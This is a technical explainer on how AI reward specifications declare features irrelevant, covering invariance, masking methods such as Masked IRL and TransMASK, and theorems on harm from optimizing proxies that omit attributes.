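# Errors in declaring which features a specification should ignore

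## What it means for a specification to ignore a feature

A specification for an AI system is a statement of what its designers want it to do, in a form that can shape its behaviour. It may be a formula that scores outcomes, a collection of human judgements, or a training method that strengthens some responses and weakens others. No specification mentions everything, but designers also deliberately decide that certain properties should make no difference. A household robot should carry a cup the same way over a white table and a brown one, and a chatbot's answer to a tax question should not score higher merely for being long. Such decisions can go wrong if an ignored property turns out to matter, or if the system keeps using a property that should have no influence.

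According to a summary in Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguish the *ideal* specification (what the designers want), the *design* specification (the blueprint they build from) and the *revealed* specification (how the system behaves). A decision to ignore a feature is part of the design specification. It may misstate what the designers want, and the system's behaviour may not reflect it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, defining a safety specification as a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable.

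### Basic terms

A *feature* is a describable property of a situation or a response. If a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a kitchen, past a laptop, to a person, the features of that situation include the laptop's position, the mug's tilt and the table's colour. Features of a chatbot's answer include its length and politeness. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, because calculation needs numbers.

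The *true reward* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. In the kitchen it covers hot coffee, a dry keyboard, an unscalded person and probably much else that nobody would think to list. The *proxy reward* is the written or learned stand-in on which the system trains. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and so writes a proxy reward that doesn't mention lava. The proxy leads to the behaviour she wants on lawns and paths, but when the robot reaches lava, it drives in.

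In much of this literature, the reward is a weighted sum, r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x), where x is a situation, each φ is a feature and each weight w sets how much that feature counts and in which direction. When nobody can write such a formula by hand, designers may train a *reward model*, which learns from human or AI judgements to score responses or states. Typically the judges pick the better of two responses, and the model learns scores whose difference predicts the pick. A *policy* is the rule or model that chooses actions or responses. Training adjusts the policy so that its choices score well on the proxy reward. The true reward affects training only through whatever part of it the proxy captures.

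### Invariance

A reward r is *invariant* to a feature f if

r(x) = r(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in f.

A specification ignores a feature f if it assigns the same value to any two situations that differ only in f. For a weighted sum of features that can vary separately, this means f has a weight of zero. The condition covers all such pairs, including situations that never came up in training, so one unequal pair is enough to disprove it, but checking a finite number of pairs can't prove it. Dietterich uses nearly the same condition in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where a set of variables is irrelevant to an action if the expected reward is equal for any two states that differ only in those variables.

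Invariance is a property of a function, whereas a *declared irrelevance* is a designer's decision, built into a system, that changes in a given feature should make no difference. The decision is mistaken if the true reward depends on that feature. Even when the decision is correct, a poor implementation can leave the proxy dependent on the feature.

The condition that two inputs "differ only in" one feature can be hard to meet. Sliding the laptop along the table changes its distance from the mug, unless the mug moves too. A reward that is invariant to the laptop's position therefore ignores that distance, which may be what the designer cared about. The problem is worse in text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider what the input would have been had some attribute Z taken another value, with everything fixed except the consequences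 of that change. If X(z) is the input that would have appeared under Z = z, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. For example, a more enthusiastic customer might write a longer and more detailed review, so the two reviews being compared may differ in length and detail as well as in mood. Sometimes nobody can produce the second input. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a response of length 100, for which it is very hard to make a counterpart of length 50. Shortening an answer that much usually removes some of its content.

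A weaker condition concerns only averages. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature *spurious* if the true reward, averaged over a fixed collection of examples, does not vary with that feature once the prompt and the other features are known. Such a feature can still correlate with reward in the raw data. Because the definition depends on the collection, a feature can be spurious on one collection but not on another.

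In this report, "invariance" always concerns changes to the input. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead applies the word to changes in the reward function. For instance, doubling every reward does not change the best policy.

### Three senses of "ignore"

In ordinary speech, "the system ignores f" can mean that the reward does not depend on f, that the policy does not respond to f, or that the system has no access to f. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

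The invariance equation defines what it means for a reward not to depend on f. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching definition for policies, in which a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to some value would change the decision in at least one possible circumstance. Language models need a looser definition, since two answers can give the same advice in entirely different words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires that two prompts which differ only in, for example, the patient's gender lead to about the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, but allows names and pronouns to change freely.

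*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will probably knock it over if the direct route is even slightly quicker. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective that omits the vase "may implicitly express indifference" to it. Anyone who wants the robot to leave the vase alone needs a reward that depends on the vase, or some general penalty for disturbing things. The robot has no use for a broken vase, so the damage is only a side effect. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction formally. Every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way, but if the variable has no influence on the reward, their test finds no incentive to control it.

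A policy may also have good reason to respond to a feature that the reward leaves out. Suppose the reward counts only the coffee that arrives in the mug. A wheeled robot that slips on wet tiles ought to slow down when it detects them, even though the reward has no term for a wet floor. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes a general case with two variables, only one of which directly causes the reward. The other affects the first variable's next value, so a state summary used for planning must include both. The stricter definition of an irrelevant variable, which *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) takes from Dietterich's later work, therefore requires that the variable never influence either the reward or the relevant variables.

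A reward can also depend on a feature that the best behaviour ignores. If the proxy subtracts a point on hot days and the robot cannot cool the kitchen, the reward depends on temperature but the best route does not. Something similar happens in language-model training. Demir and colleagues point out that GRPO, a common training method, compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a flat bonus for every answer to prompts from one group cancels out. But a reward model that prefers a warm tone for one group and a plain list for another shifts behaviour, because it changes which response scores highest.

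Withholding a feature from a system stops the system from responding to it only when nothing else the system receives depends on that feature. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects later grades, and gender affects neither. The predictor never receives the student's race, yet every optimal policy responds to race through the school. The predictor does receive gender, but an optimal policy can ignore it. Withholding a feature also does not prevent a system from affecting it, since a kitchen robot without a sensor for laptops can still pour coffee on one.

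### Why designers declare irrelevance

Data alone rarely determine which features matter. Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. In some cases this ambiguity is harmless because all the candidates lead to the same behaviour, but in others it is not.

Suppose a person teaches the robot by guiding its arm. The training kitchen has a white table with the laptop on it and an empty brown table beside it, and the person always carries the mug over the brown one. Both "stay away from the laptop" and "stay over brown surfaces" fit these demonstrations. If the designer declares the table's colour irrelevant, that rules out the second explanation without further demonstrations.

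Declaring that a feature should be ignored reduces the number of possible rewards. Suppose each feature has a weight of plus one, minus one or zero, as in the simulated preferences in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025). The laptop's position (measured, say, as distance from the mug), the mug's tilt and the table's colour then allow 3³ − 1 = 26 rewards, excluding the one where every weight is zero. Without colour there are 3² − 1 = 8. Declarations also reduce what a system has to store and learn. In Dietterich's taxi problem, where a simulated taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination, a standard method must learn 3,000 values, while a method that divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks and drops irrelevant variables at each stage needs 632.

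A designer cannot safely infer from demonstrations that a feature is irrelevant. The mug may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances even if the person cares about distance. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain why in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a given path τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that care. Because only the product βᵢθᵢ enters the formula, a person who does not care about the laptop (θ near zero) produces the same kind of data as one who was too busy keeping the mug upright to attend to it (β near zero).

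A specification can distinguish a feature that does not matter from one whose relevance is unknown. In a later method, described in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort features into well supervised, underspecified and irrelevant. The robot starts with an estimated weight of zero for both underspecified and irrelevant features. Its belief about the irrelevant ones is concentrated around zero, so the person's answers must overcome that belief to change the weight. Its belief about the underspecified ones is flat, so the answers determine the weight. Declaring a feature irrelevant is therefore the stronger commitment, and lack of evidence alone does not justify it.

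### The possible errors

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) say in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that the features a robot's learning relies on should capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant. Either requirement can fail on its own. A *wrongly ignored feature* is declared irrelevant but affects what the designer wants. A *wrongly kept feature* should make no difference but still influences the reward or the behaviour. A *scope error* occurs when a declaration that is correct in some contexts is applied in others where it is wrong.

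| Error | What the system has built in | What the designer wants | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ignored feature | The laptop's position makes no difference | Coffee kept clear of the laptop | Takes the shortest path, over the laptop |
| Wrongly kept feature | Brown tables score higher than white ones | The same care over any table | Carries the mug over a laptop that stands on a brown table |
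| Scope error | The mug's tilt makes no difference, a rule settled with an empty mug | A level mug whenever there is coffee in it | Tips a full mug and scalds the person |

The robot harms the laptop because the proxy counts only time. Suppose the proxy subtracts one point per second, the direct path over the laptop takes six seconds and the detour takes eight. The proxy scores them −6 and −8, so the robot takes the direct path. If the true reward also subtracts ten points for passing over the laptop, the true scores are −16 and −8, so the detour is better.

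The brown table example uses the same demonstrator's kitchen, but the designer has declared nothing about colour. The robot learned to favour brown because brown and safe went together, and the mistake stays hidden until someone puts a laptop on a brown table. Wrongly keeping a feature in this way can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the feedback in training was correct. The two errors can also make each other worse. If the designer declares the laptop's position irrelevant and says nothing about colour, the robot can no longer use the correct explanation of the demonstrations but can still use the wrong one, colour.

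Scope errors are perhaps the easiest to make, because the declaration was true when somebody checked it. The equality r(x) = r(x′) holds for pairs within some set of contexts C, but the system applies it outside C. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove. While the stove is cold, a robot two steps away and a robot ten steps away are equally well placed, so the reward can ignore distance. Once the stove heats up, distance matters, even though the person's preference for safety has not changed. In Dietterich's taxi problem, the passenger's destination is irrelevant while the taxi is on its way to the pickup and decisive afterwards. The method is safe because it limits the declaration to the pickup stage. Similarly, a rule could have ignored the mug's tilt only when the mug was empty.

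Looking at the system alone is not enough to assign any of these labels, because each describes how the system compares with what somebody wants. Veitch and colleagues make a similar point about spurious features, noting that whether a film's genre may properly influence a prediction of its rating depends on what the prediction is for. Demir and colleagues add that invariance is not always desirable, since some tasks require different answers for different groups. A patient's sex should not change advice on how to book an appointment, but it may well change advice on which screening tests to have.

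## Masks and penalties that make a learned reward ignore a feature

Recorded demonstrations don't show a robot which details were incidental. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from dashboard video in which a brake light is visible. It learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well but fails on the road. Covering the light makes the system drive better. The central finding of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) was that such extra information can harm an imitator. Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that when distractor features are present, the trained policy ends up in situations much less like those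 from which the reward was learned.

A *mask* is a list of ones and zeros specifying, for each input, whether the reward may depend on it.

### From an instruction to a masked reward

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, is a clear example because declaring which features to ignore is a separate, visible step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. Here, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The robot's state s at each moment consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of its hand, nine for the hand's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. A neural network takes the state and a written instruction ℓ and returns a reward r(s | ℓ). A path's reward is the sum of the rewards of its states.

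As in the model of Merker and colleagues, the probability that a person picks a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward. The demonstration loss, L_IRL, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated paths under the current reward, so it falls as the reward of those paths rises relative to the alternatives.

A mask narrows the choice among many possible rewards. Hwang and colleagues give the language model GPT-4o the instruction and a description of the 19 components, and it returns a one for each component that matters and a zero for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and drops the rest. If a mask dropped the laptop's coordinates, the network could not compute the laptop's distance from the hand, because it needs both positions.

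A *hard mask* multiplies each component by its entry in the mask, which sets the irrelevant ones to zero before the network receives them. The reward then cannot depend on them, whatever the demonstrations contain. A *soft mask* leaves the state intact and charges the network for using the irrelevant components. Training makes a copy s⁽ʲ⁾ of each state in which component j has a random number between 0 and 1 added to it, and compares the two rewards:

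L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

The factor (1 − mⱼ) equals one for an irrelevant component and zero for a relevant one, so the penalty applies only to irrelevant components. The term between the bars is how much the reward changes when only component j changes. It is zero if the reward is invariant to that component at that state. The weight λ sets how much a violation counts relative to a poor fit to the demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the physical robot.

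Before the idea was used for robot rewards, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) applied it to classifiers. ItPenalizes the gradient of each input marked irrelevant, meaning the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. The penalty shrinks these gradients but does not enlarge those of relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The masking loss is similarly one-sided, since it penalizes the network for using a component marked 0 but not for neglecting a component marked 1.

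This kind of penalty constrains the reward only near the training examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network with the gradient penalty and found that its decision boundary did not vary with the irrelevant input at any training point but curved with it elsewhere. Strongly smoothing the whole model straightened the boundary, but smoothing can also weaken the model's use of relevant inputs. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest gradient anywhere within a set distance of each example. They approximate this maximum because finding it exactly is infeasible for complex models. They report accuracy about 6% higher on average than earlier methods, and their experiments suggest that mask quality matters more than the number of masks. Masked IRL shifts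 a component by up to a full unit, which tests more than the local gradient, but it too starts only from demonstrated states.

The form of the penalty matters when there are many irrelevant inputs. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with one relevant input, which is a noisy version of the right answer, and D irrelevant inputs that happen to equal the answer exactly. Training adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs to discourage their use. The relevant input ends up with weight K/(K + D), where 1/K is the variance of the noise in the relevant input. With K = 10, ten irrelevant inputs take half the weight and ninety take nine tenths. This happens because the added noise creates a penalty proportional to the sum of the irrelevant inputs' squared weights, and spreading a given total over many inputs makes that sum small. The masking loss in *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for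 Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, an earlier account of Masked IRL by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu, uses squared differences, so it would have the same weakness. The later version uses absolute differences, which remove the weakness for a linear reward because a total weight of one incurs the same penalty whether it is on one input or spread over ninety.

### What λ does when the mask is wrong

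Suppose a person carries a mug through a kitchen ten times. Each time she chooses between two paths that differ only in whether they pass over a laptop, and nine times she takes the one that stays clear. If the reward gives w points for staying clear, the learner estimates the chance that she takes the clear path as 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Now suppose the mask wrongly declares clearance from the laptop irrelevant.

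For simplicity, suppose each path has a single state and clearance is one of its components. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to that component changes the reward by |w|/2 on average, so the soft mask adds a penalty of λ|w|/2 to the loss. Training minimizes the total loss per demonstration over w.

| Treatment of clearance | Learned w | Demonstration loss | Penalty | Total loss | Estimated chance of the clear path |
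|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 90% |
| Hard mask | No effect | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Soft mask, λ = 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.336 | 0.087 | 0.423 | 85% |
| Soft mask, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

With a small λ, the demonstrations mostly override the mistaken mask. With a large λ, keeping w at 2.20 would give a loss of 0.325 + 1.10, about twice the loss from ignoring the laptop, so the soft mask behaves exactly like the hard one. The switch happens at λ = 0.8, but this threshold depends on the units and the number of states in a path, so it can't be compared with the values of 10 and 1 that Hwang and colleagues used.

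A smaller λ also weakens correct masks. Suppose the person took the path nearer the window six times out of ten by chance, and the mask correctly marks the window as irrelevant. Considered on its own, the window stops affecting the learned reward once λ reaches 0.2. A λ of 0.4 would therefore remove the window's effect and keep the laptop's, with an estimated 70% chance of the clear path. A soft mask raises the amount of evidence needed for a feature to affect the reward, so it tolerates errors when the demonstrations show a stronger pattern for relevant features than for irrelevant ones. *Right for the Right Reasons* recommends choosing λ so that the two parts of the loss have similar orders of magnitude, which is a sensible starting point but doesn't account for how often the masks are wrong.

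The example is less reassuring if another feature can stand in for the laptop. Suppose the clear path again always runs over a brown table and the other over a white one, and the mask allows colour. The learner can then move all the weight from clearance to colour. This returns the demonstration loss to 0.325 with zero penalty, and it is the best solution for any positive λ. A hard mask gives the same result. The training loss is as low as with no mask, so the designer can't detect the problem from it. If someone later puts the laptop on the brown table, this reward favours the path that passes over the laptop at odds of nine to one.

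### The Masked IRL experiment

Hwang and colleagues gave each simulated user a preference over five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. As in the earlier count of rewards, each feature has three possible weights, which makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. They built 20 arrangements of the objects, each with 10 pairs of start and end points and five paths per pair. They trained the models on 40 preferences, then briefly fine-tuned them on 30 new ones.

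The comparison had five versions. Two used soft masks and two used hard masks. For each type, one version used correct masks taken from the simulated preference and the other used masks written by GPT-4o. The fifth version received the instruction but no mask. The measure was the win rate, the share of pairs of unseen paths that the learned reward ranked in the same order as the user's true reward. Guessing would give 50%.

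Soft masks matched or beat the version without masks throughout. Hwang and colleagues plot the win rates as curves and report an overall advantage of up to 15% over earlier language-conditioned methods. To match soft masks, hard masks needed up to 33% more demonstrations, and the version without masks needed 4.7 times as many. The earlier account of the method also covers a setting with a separate model for each preference. There the benefit was greatest when the user cared about one feature and shrank as the number rose to five, as one would expect when the mask has less to remove.

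With correct masks, hard masking also beat the version without masks. With GPT-4o's masks it did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues say this is likely because hard masks stop the model from learning from relevant components that the mask has dropped by mistake. That would explain the pattern, since more demonstrations can't teach the model anything about a component that is zero in every state, so the hard-masked model stops improving while the other methods continue to improve.

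λ alone may not explain why soft masks held up, since a high enough λ would have made them fail in the same way. Two other differences probably helped. One network served all the preferences, so a mistaken mask for one instruction competed with correct masks for similar instructions. And a soft mask acts only during training. A new instruction goes straight into the finished network, whereas hard masking needs a fresh mask, with fresh opportunities for error, every time.

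The researchers then moved to a physical robot arm, which two experts guided through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Soft masks again had the highest win rates, and rewards learned with them varied least when the researchers added noise to irrelevant components. The second result mostly confirms that training worked as intended, because the masking loss penalizes almost exactly that variation. Regret, the true reward lost when the robot picks the path that its learned reward ranks highest, is more informative, and it was also substantially lower with soft masks.

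### Which errors the masks contained

If hard masks failed because GPT-4o dropped components that mattered, its masks should contain such errors. Hwang and colleagues report the accuracy of the masks, but for a second experiment, which used vague instructions such as "Stay away" or "Table". In that experiment, GPT-5 first compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposed clearer commands. The right one was among them 76.4% of the time.

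| Instruction used to write the mask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

A one in the mask marks a component as relevant. On the usual reading, *precision* is then the share of components marked relevant that really were, and *recall* is the share of truly relevant components that the mask marked as relevant. Subtracting each from 1 gives the share of kept components that were irrelevant and the share of relevant components that were ignored. With ambiguous instructions, 47% of the components that the masks kept were irrelevant, and the masks ignored 9% of the relevant ones. With clear instructions, 21% of the kept components were irrelevant, and the masks ignored none of the relevant ones.

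Clarifying the instructions mainly reduced the number of wrongly kept components. Recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882, although all the measures improved according to the caption to these figures. With standard errors of 0.009 and 0.024, the fall could easily be noise, but there is no sign that clarification restored components that the masks had wrongly dropped.

The experiment in which hard masks did badly used clear instructions. The researchers attribute the result only to masks dropping relevant components, but in the row for clear instructions, the masks never did this. Taken at face value, the figures count against the explanation. A mask that keeps too much still removes some distractions, and it is hard to see why removing those would make the results worse.

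But the two experiments used different preferences. The accuracy figures come from six simple preferences about staying near or far from the table, the laptop or the person, each involving only one feature. The hard masks failed on preferences that combined up to five features, including the person's face and the mug's orientation. To mask orientation correctly, GPT-4o must work out which of nine entries in a rotation matrix describes whether the mug is upright, and none of the six simple preferences requires this. Perfect recall on "Stay away from the laptop" is therefore weak evidence about recall on an instruction with four clauses and a rotation. The explanation is plausible but untested, and recall figures for the first experiment's own masks would do much to settle it.

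In the second experiment, hard masks still clearly outperformed no mask on the training preferences, even though they dropped about a tenth of the relevant components.

Each of these masks also covers a whole demonstration, so it can't mark the mug's tilt as irrelevant until someone pours the coffee and relevant afterwards. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which Masked IRL builds on, lets the mask change from moment to moment. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill, and its velocity reading is noisy on part of the track. The car's previous action helps show which way it is moving there, but misleads the learner elsewhere. A policy that ignored the previous action only where a trained predictor classified it as irrelevant scored −139.5, compared with −170.4 for one that always ignored it and −194 for one that always had access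 to it (higher is better). The predictor learned from labels on a tenth of the data.

### Masks learned from the demonstrations themselves

In these methods, the declarations come from a person, a language model or a predictor trained on human labels. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) needs no declarations and trains a policy directly, without learning a reward. It multiplies the state by a matrix of learned weights before the policy receives it. The weights in each row must add up to one, so giving one component more weight leaves less for the others. The only training signal is the difference between the policy's actions and the person's. There is no λ to choose, which was part of the motivation. Parekh and colleagues point out that in methods that compress the whole state, too light a penalty lets irrelevant information through and too heavy a penalty discards what the policy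 needs.

The researchers tested TransMASK on three simulated tasks, such as picking up a green block among four blocks of other colours. The learned weights concentrated on the robot and the target, while the weights on the table and background shrank towards zero. TransMASK beat every alternative in the training scene. When the researchers changed the table and the lighting, every policy's performance dropped by at least 45%. TransMASK's fell by about half, though it still did best in nearly all the comparisons. The reported gain over the alternatives in changed scenes is 30% or more in the abstract but approximately 9% in the introduction, so its size is unclear.

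Parekh and colleagues say the drop occurred because features from a vision network mix relevant and irrelevant information, and some of those features kept small weights. The training data may also have contributed. The other blocks landed in random places, so the demonstrations contained plenty of evidence that their positions didn't affect what the person did, but the table was the same wooden one every time. Demonstrations can't show whether a feature matters if it never varies, so a mask learned from them won't necessarily give it a weight of exactly zero.

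A feature that varies together with the right one is a worse problem. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that in small datasets irrelevant features may correlate with actions by accident and so end up in the mask. In the kitchen with the brown table, a learned mask could select colour as easily as clearance. A mask written from the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't have this problem, because the instruction contains information that the demonstrations lack. When the instruction is only "Stay away", Masked IRL partly has the problem again, because it infers the missing word from the demonstrated path. A path that curves away from both the laptop and the person is consistent with two different masks.

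Pfrommer and colleagues also learn a mask without labels, but they start the demonstrations from random states, which breaks some of the accidental links. Their method keeps an observation if any part of the starting state is statistically linked to both that observation and the expert's later actions, and masks it otherwise. They prove that this never masks an observation the expert uses, provided, among other things, that the expert's way of reacting stays the same over time and the statistical tests detect every real link. Under those conditions, the method's only errors are keeping features it should have masked. For the coffee robot, the equivalent would be to start some demonstrations with the laptop on the brown table, or to ask the person whether colour matters.

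## Features left out of an objective that is then optimized

A feature that the designer never lists has a weight of zero, just as if the designer had listed it and then masked it as irrelevant.

A weight of zero neither rewards nor penalizes a soaked laptop. But because the robot uses the reward to pick its path, it gives up the laptop's safety to save two seconds. If the reward only graded paths the robot had already taken, leaving the laptop out would only make the grades less accurate.

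### A budget shared by four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person wants more of each. True utility U, the model's name for the true reward, therefore rises with every attribute. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing about the route the robot takes.

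One example is a system that recommends posts and videos. The company cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the four values' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

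Suppose every floor is 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to exactly 100, so the whole budget is already in use. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and takes equally from the other two, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
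|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works very well for the first half of the optimization. Because the budget limits the sum of squares, raising a small number uses less of the budget than raising a large one by the same amount. At the start, a little extra revenue therefore reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the exchange is one for one, and true utility has reached the highest value the budget allows. By (7, 7, 1, 1), a little extra revenue reduces diversity by seven times as much, but the system keeps increasing revenue because diversity isn't in the proxy. Over the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 and true utility loses 1.86.

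A company that tested the system only over the first half of this process would have had good evidence that the omission was harmless, because every rise in the proxy up to that point came with a rise in true utility.

The damage also depends on how many attributes the proxy leaves out. With the same budget and floors, optimizing a proxy that counts one attribute leads to a true utility of 10. Counting any two leads to 14.1, counting three to 17.3 and counting all four to 20. The company started at 16, so it would still be better off with a proxy that counts three.

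### Why the missing attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If the robot had settled on a state in which diversity was still above its floor, lowering diversity slightly would leave room for a little more revenue, because the constraint rises with every attribute. The new state would be possible and have higher proxy utility, so the old state wasn't the best one for the proxy, and the robot wouldn't have settled there.

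The argument works only if the omitted feature competes with a named one for a scarce resource, such as time. A robot that ignores the colour of the kitchen table gains nothing by changing it, because that would save no time. But keeping clear of the laptop takes time, so a robot that ignores the laptop can finish sooner by passing close to it. Designers who leave a feature out need to ask whether anybody cares about it and whether making it worse would improve anything in the objective.

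Theorem 1 doesn't establish that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be suboptimal. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is as bad as one likes. Ignoring the floors for now, the theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have true utility of at least u is compact. For sets of this kind, compact means closed and bounded, so anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually reaches states that are either impossible or have true utility below u.

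By the theorem, this condition is equivalent to the following statement. For any level u, however low, and any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower if any one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof that compactness leads to this result reuses the earlier trade. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility. Moving a little from the unmentioned attribute to a named one in that state raises the proxy further, so the new state's true utility must be below u. A robot that maximizes the proxy, whatever its algorithm, reaches a proxy utility at least that high, so it also ends with true utility below u. The floor matters because it could block the trade.

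Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a two-feature example to show the effect of a feature's floor, the lowest value it can take. The features are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With both floors at 0, a robot that maximizes the proxy reaches x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of 4.25. If the floor for beauty is −10, the robot reaches x = 4.32, and true utility falls to about −5.7. If that floor is −100, true utility is about −95.7, because the robot gives up 100 more units of beauty than it did with a floor of 0 and gains only 0.07 units of happiness.

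### When the floor prevents the harm

Neth uses this example to object to Theorem 2. With the floors back at 0 and a starting point of (2, 2), true utility starts at 4, and maximizing happiness alone raises it to 4.25, a small improvement. The compactness condition holds, but optimizing the proxy does no harm because beauty had only two units to lose. Theorem 2 concerns what would happen if some floor were low enough, and in a given case it may not be, so the condition is too weak to show that optimizing the proxy would do harm in that case.

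The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some value, the set of states with at least that utility contains every state that satisfies the constraint. Without floors, that set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth shows that this has little to do with the harm by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The compactness condition held before the change and fails after it, yet maximizing happiness still leads to the same lopsided state, and people who preferred the balanced state still do.

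I think both objections succeed, and they matter in practice because designers rarely know how bad things could get but often know something about how things are now. Neth proposes two conditions that use this knowledge.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one feature omitted from the proxy above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this means that maximizing the proxy can't produce the best outcome. The condition is easy to satisfy, but it can fail. For example, if the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, then true utility is highest when x is at its minimum, so omitting x from the proxy does no harm.

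The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. In the kitchen, it would hold if no amount of saved time could make up for a soaked laptop. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy leads to a state worse than the starting one.

| Start (happiness, beauty) | True utility at the start | After maximizing happiness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
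|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4.25 | Holds | Fails |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 4.25 | Holds | Holds |

The best state in both rows is about (3.32, 3.32), where beauty is well above its floor, so Minimal Balance holds regardless of the starting state. Actual Balance holds only for the better starting state, which is also the one from which optimization does harm.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommendation system starts at 16 and ends at 14.1, but if diversity alone fell to zero, the other three attributes could still total 17.3. The same is true of well-being, so the condition fails even though the company ends up worse off. A weaker version, which compares the present only with states where all the unmentioned features are at their floors, would cover this case, and the rest of the argument would still follow from Theorem 1.

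All these results describe where optimization ends. As Neth points out, they don't show how fast it gets there, and true utility may rise for a long time first or fall from the start.

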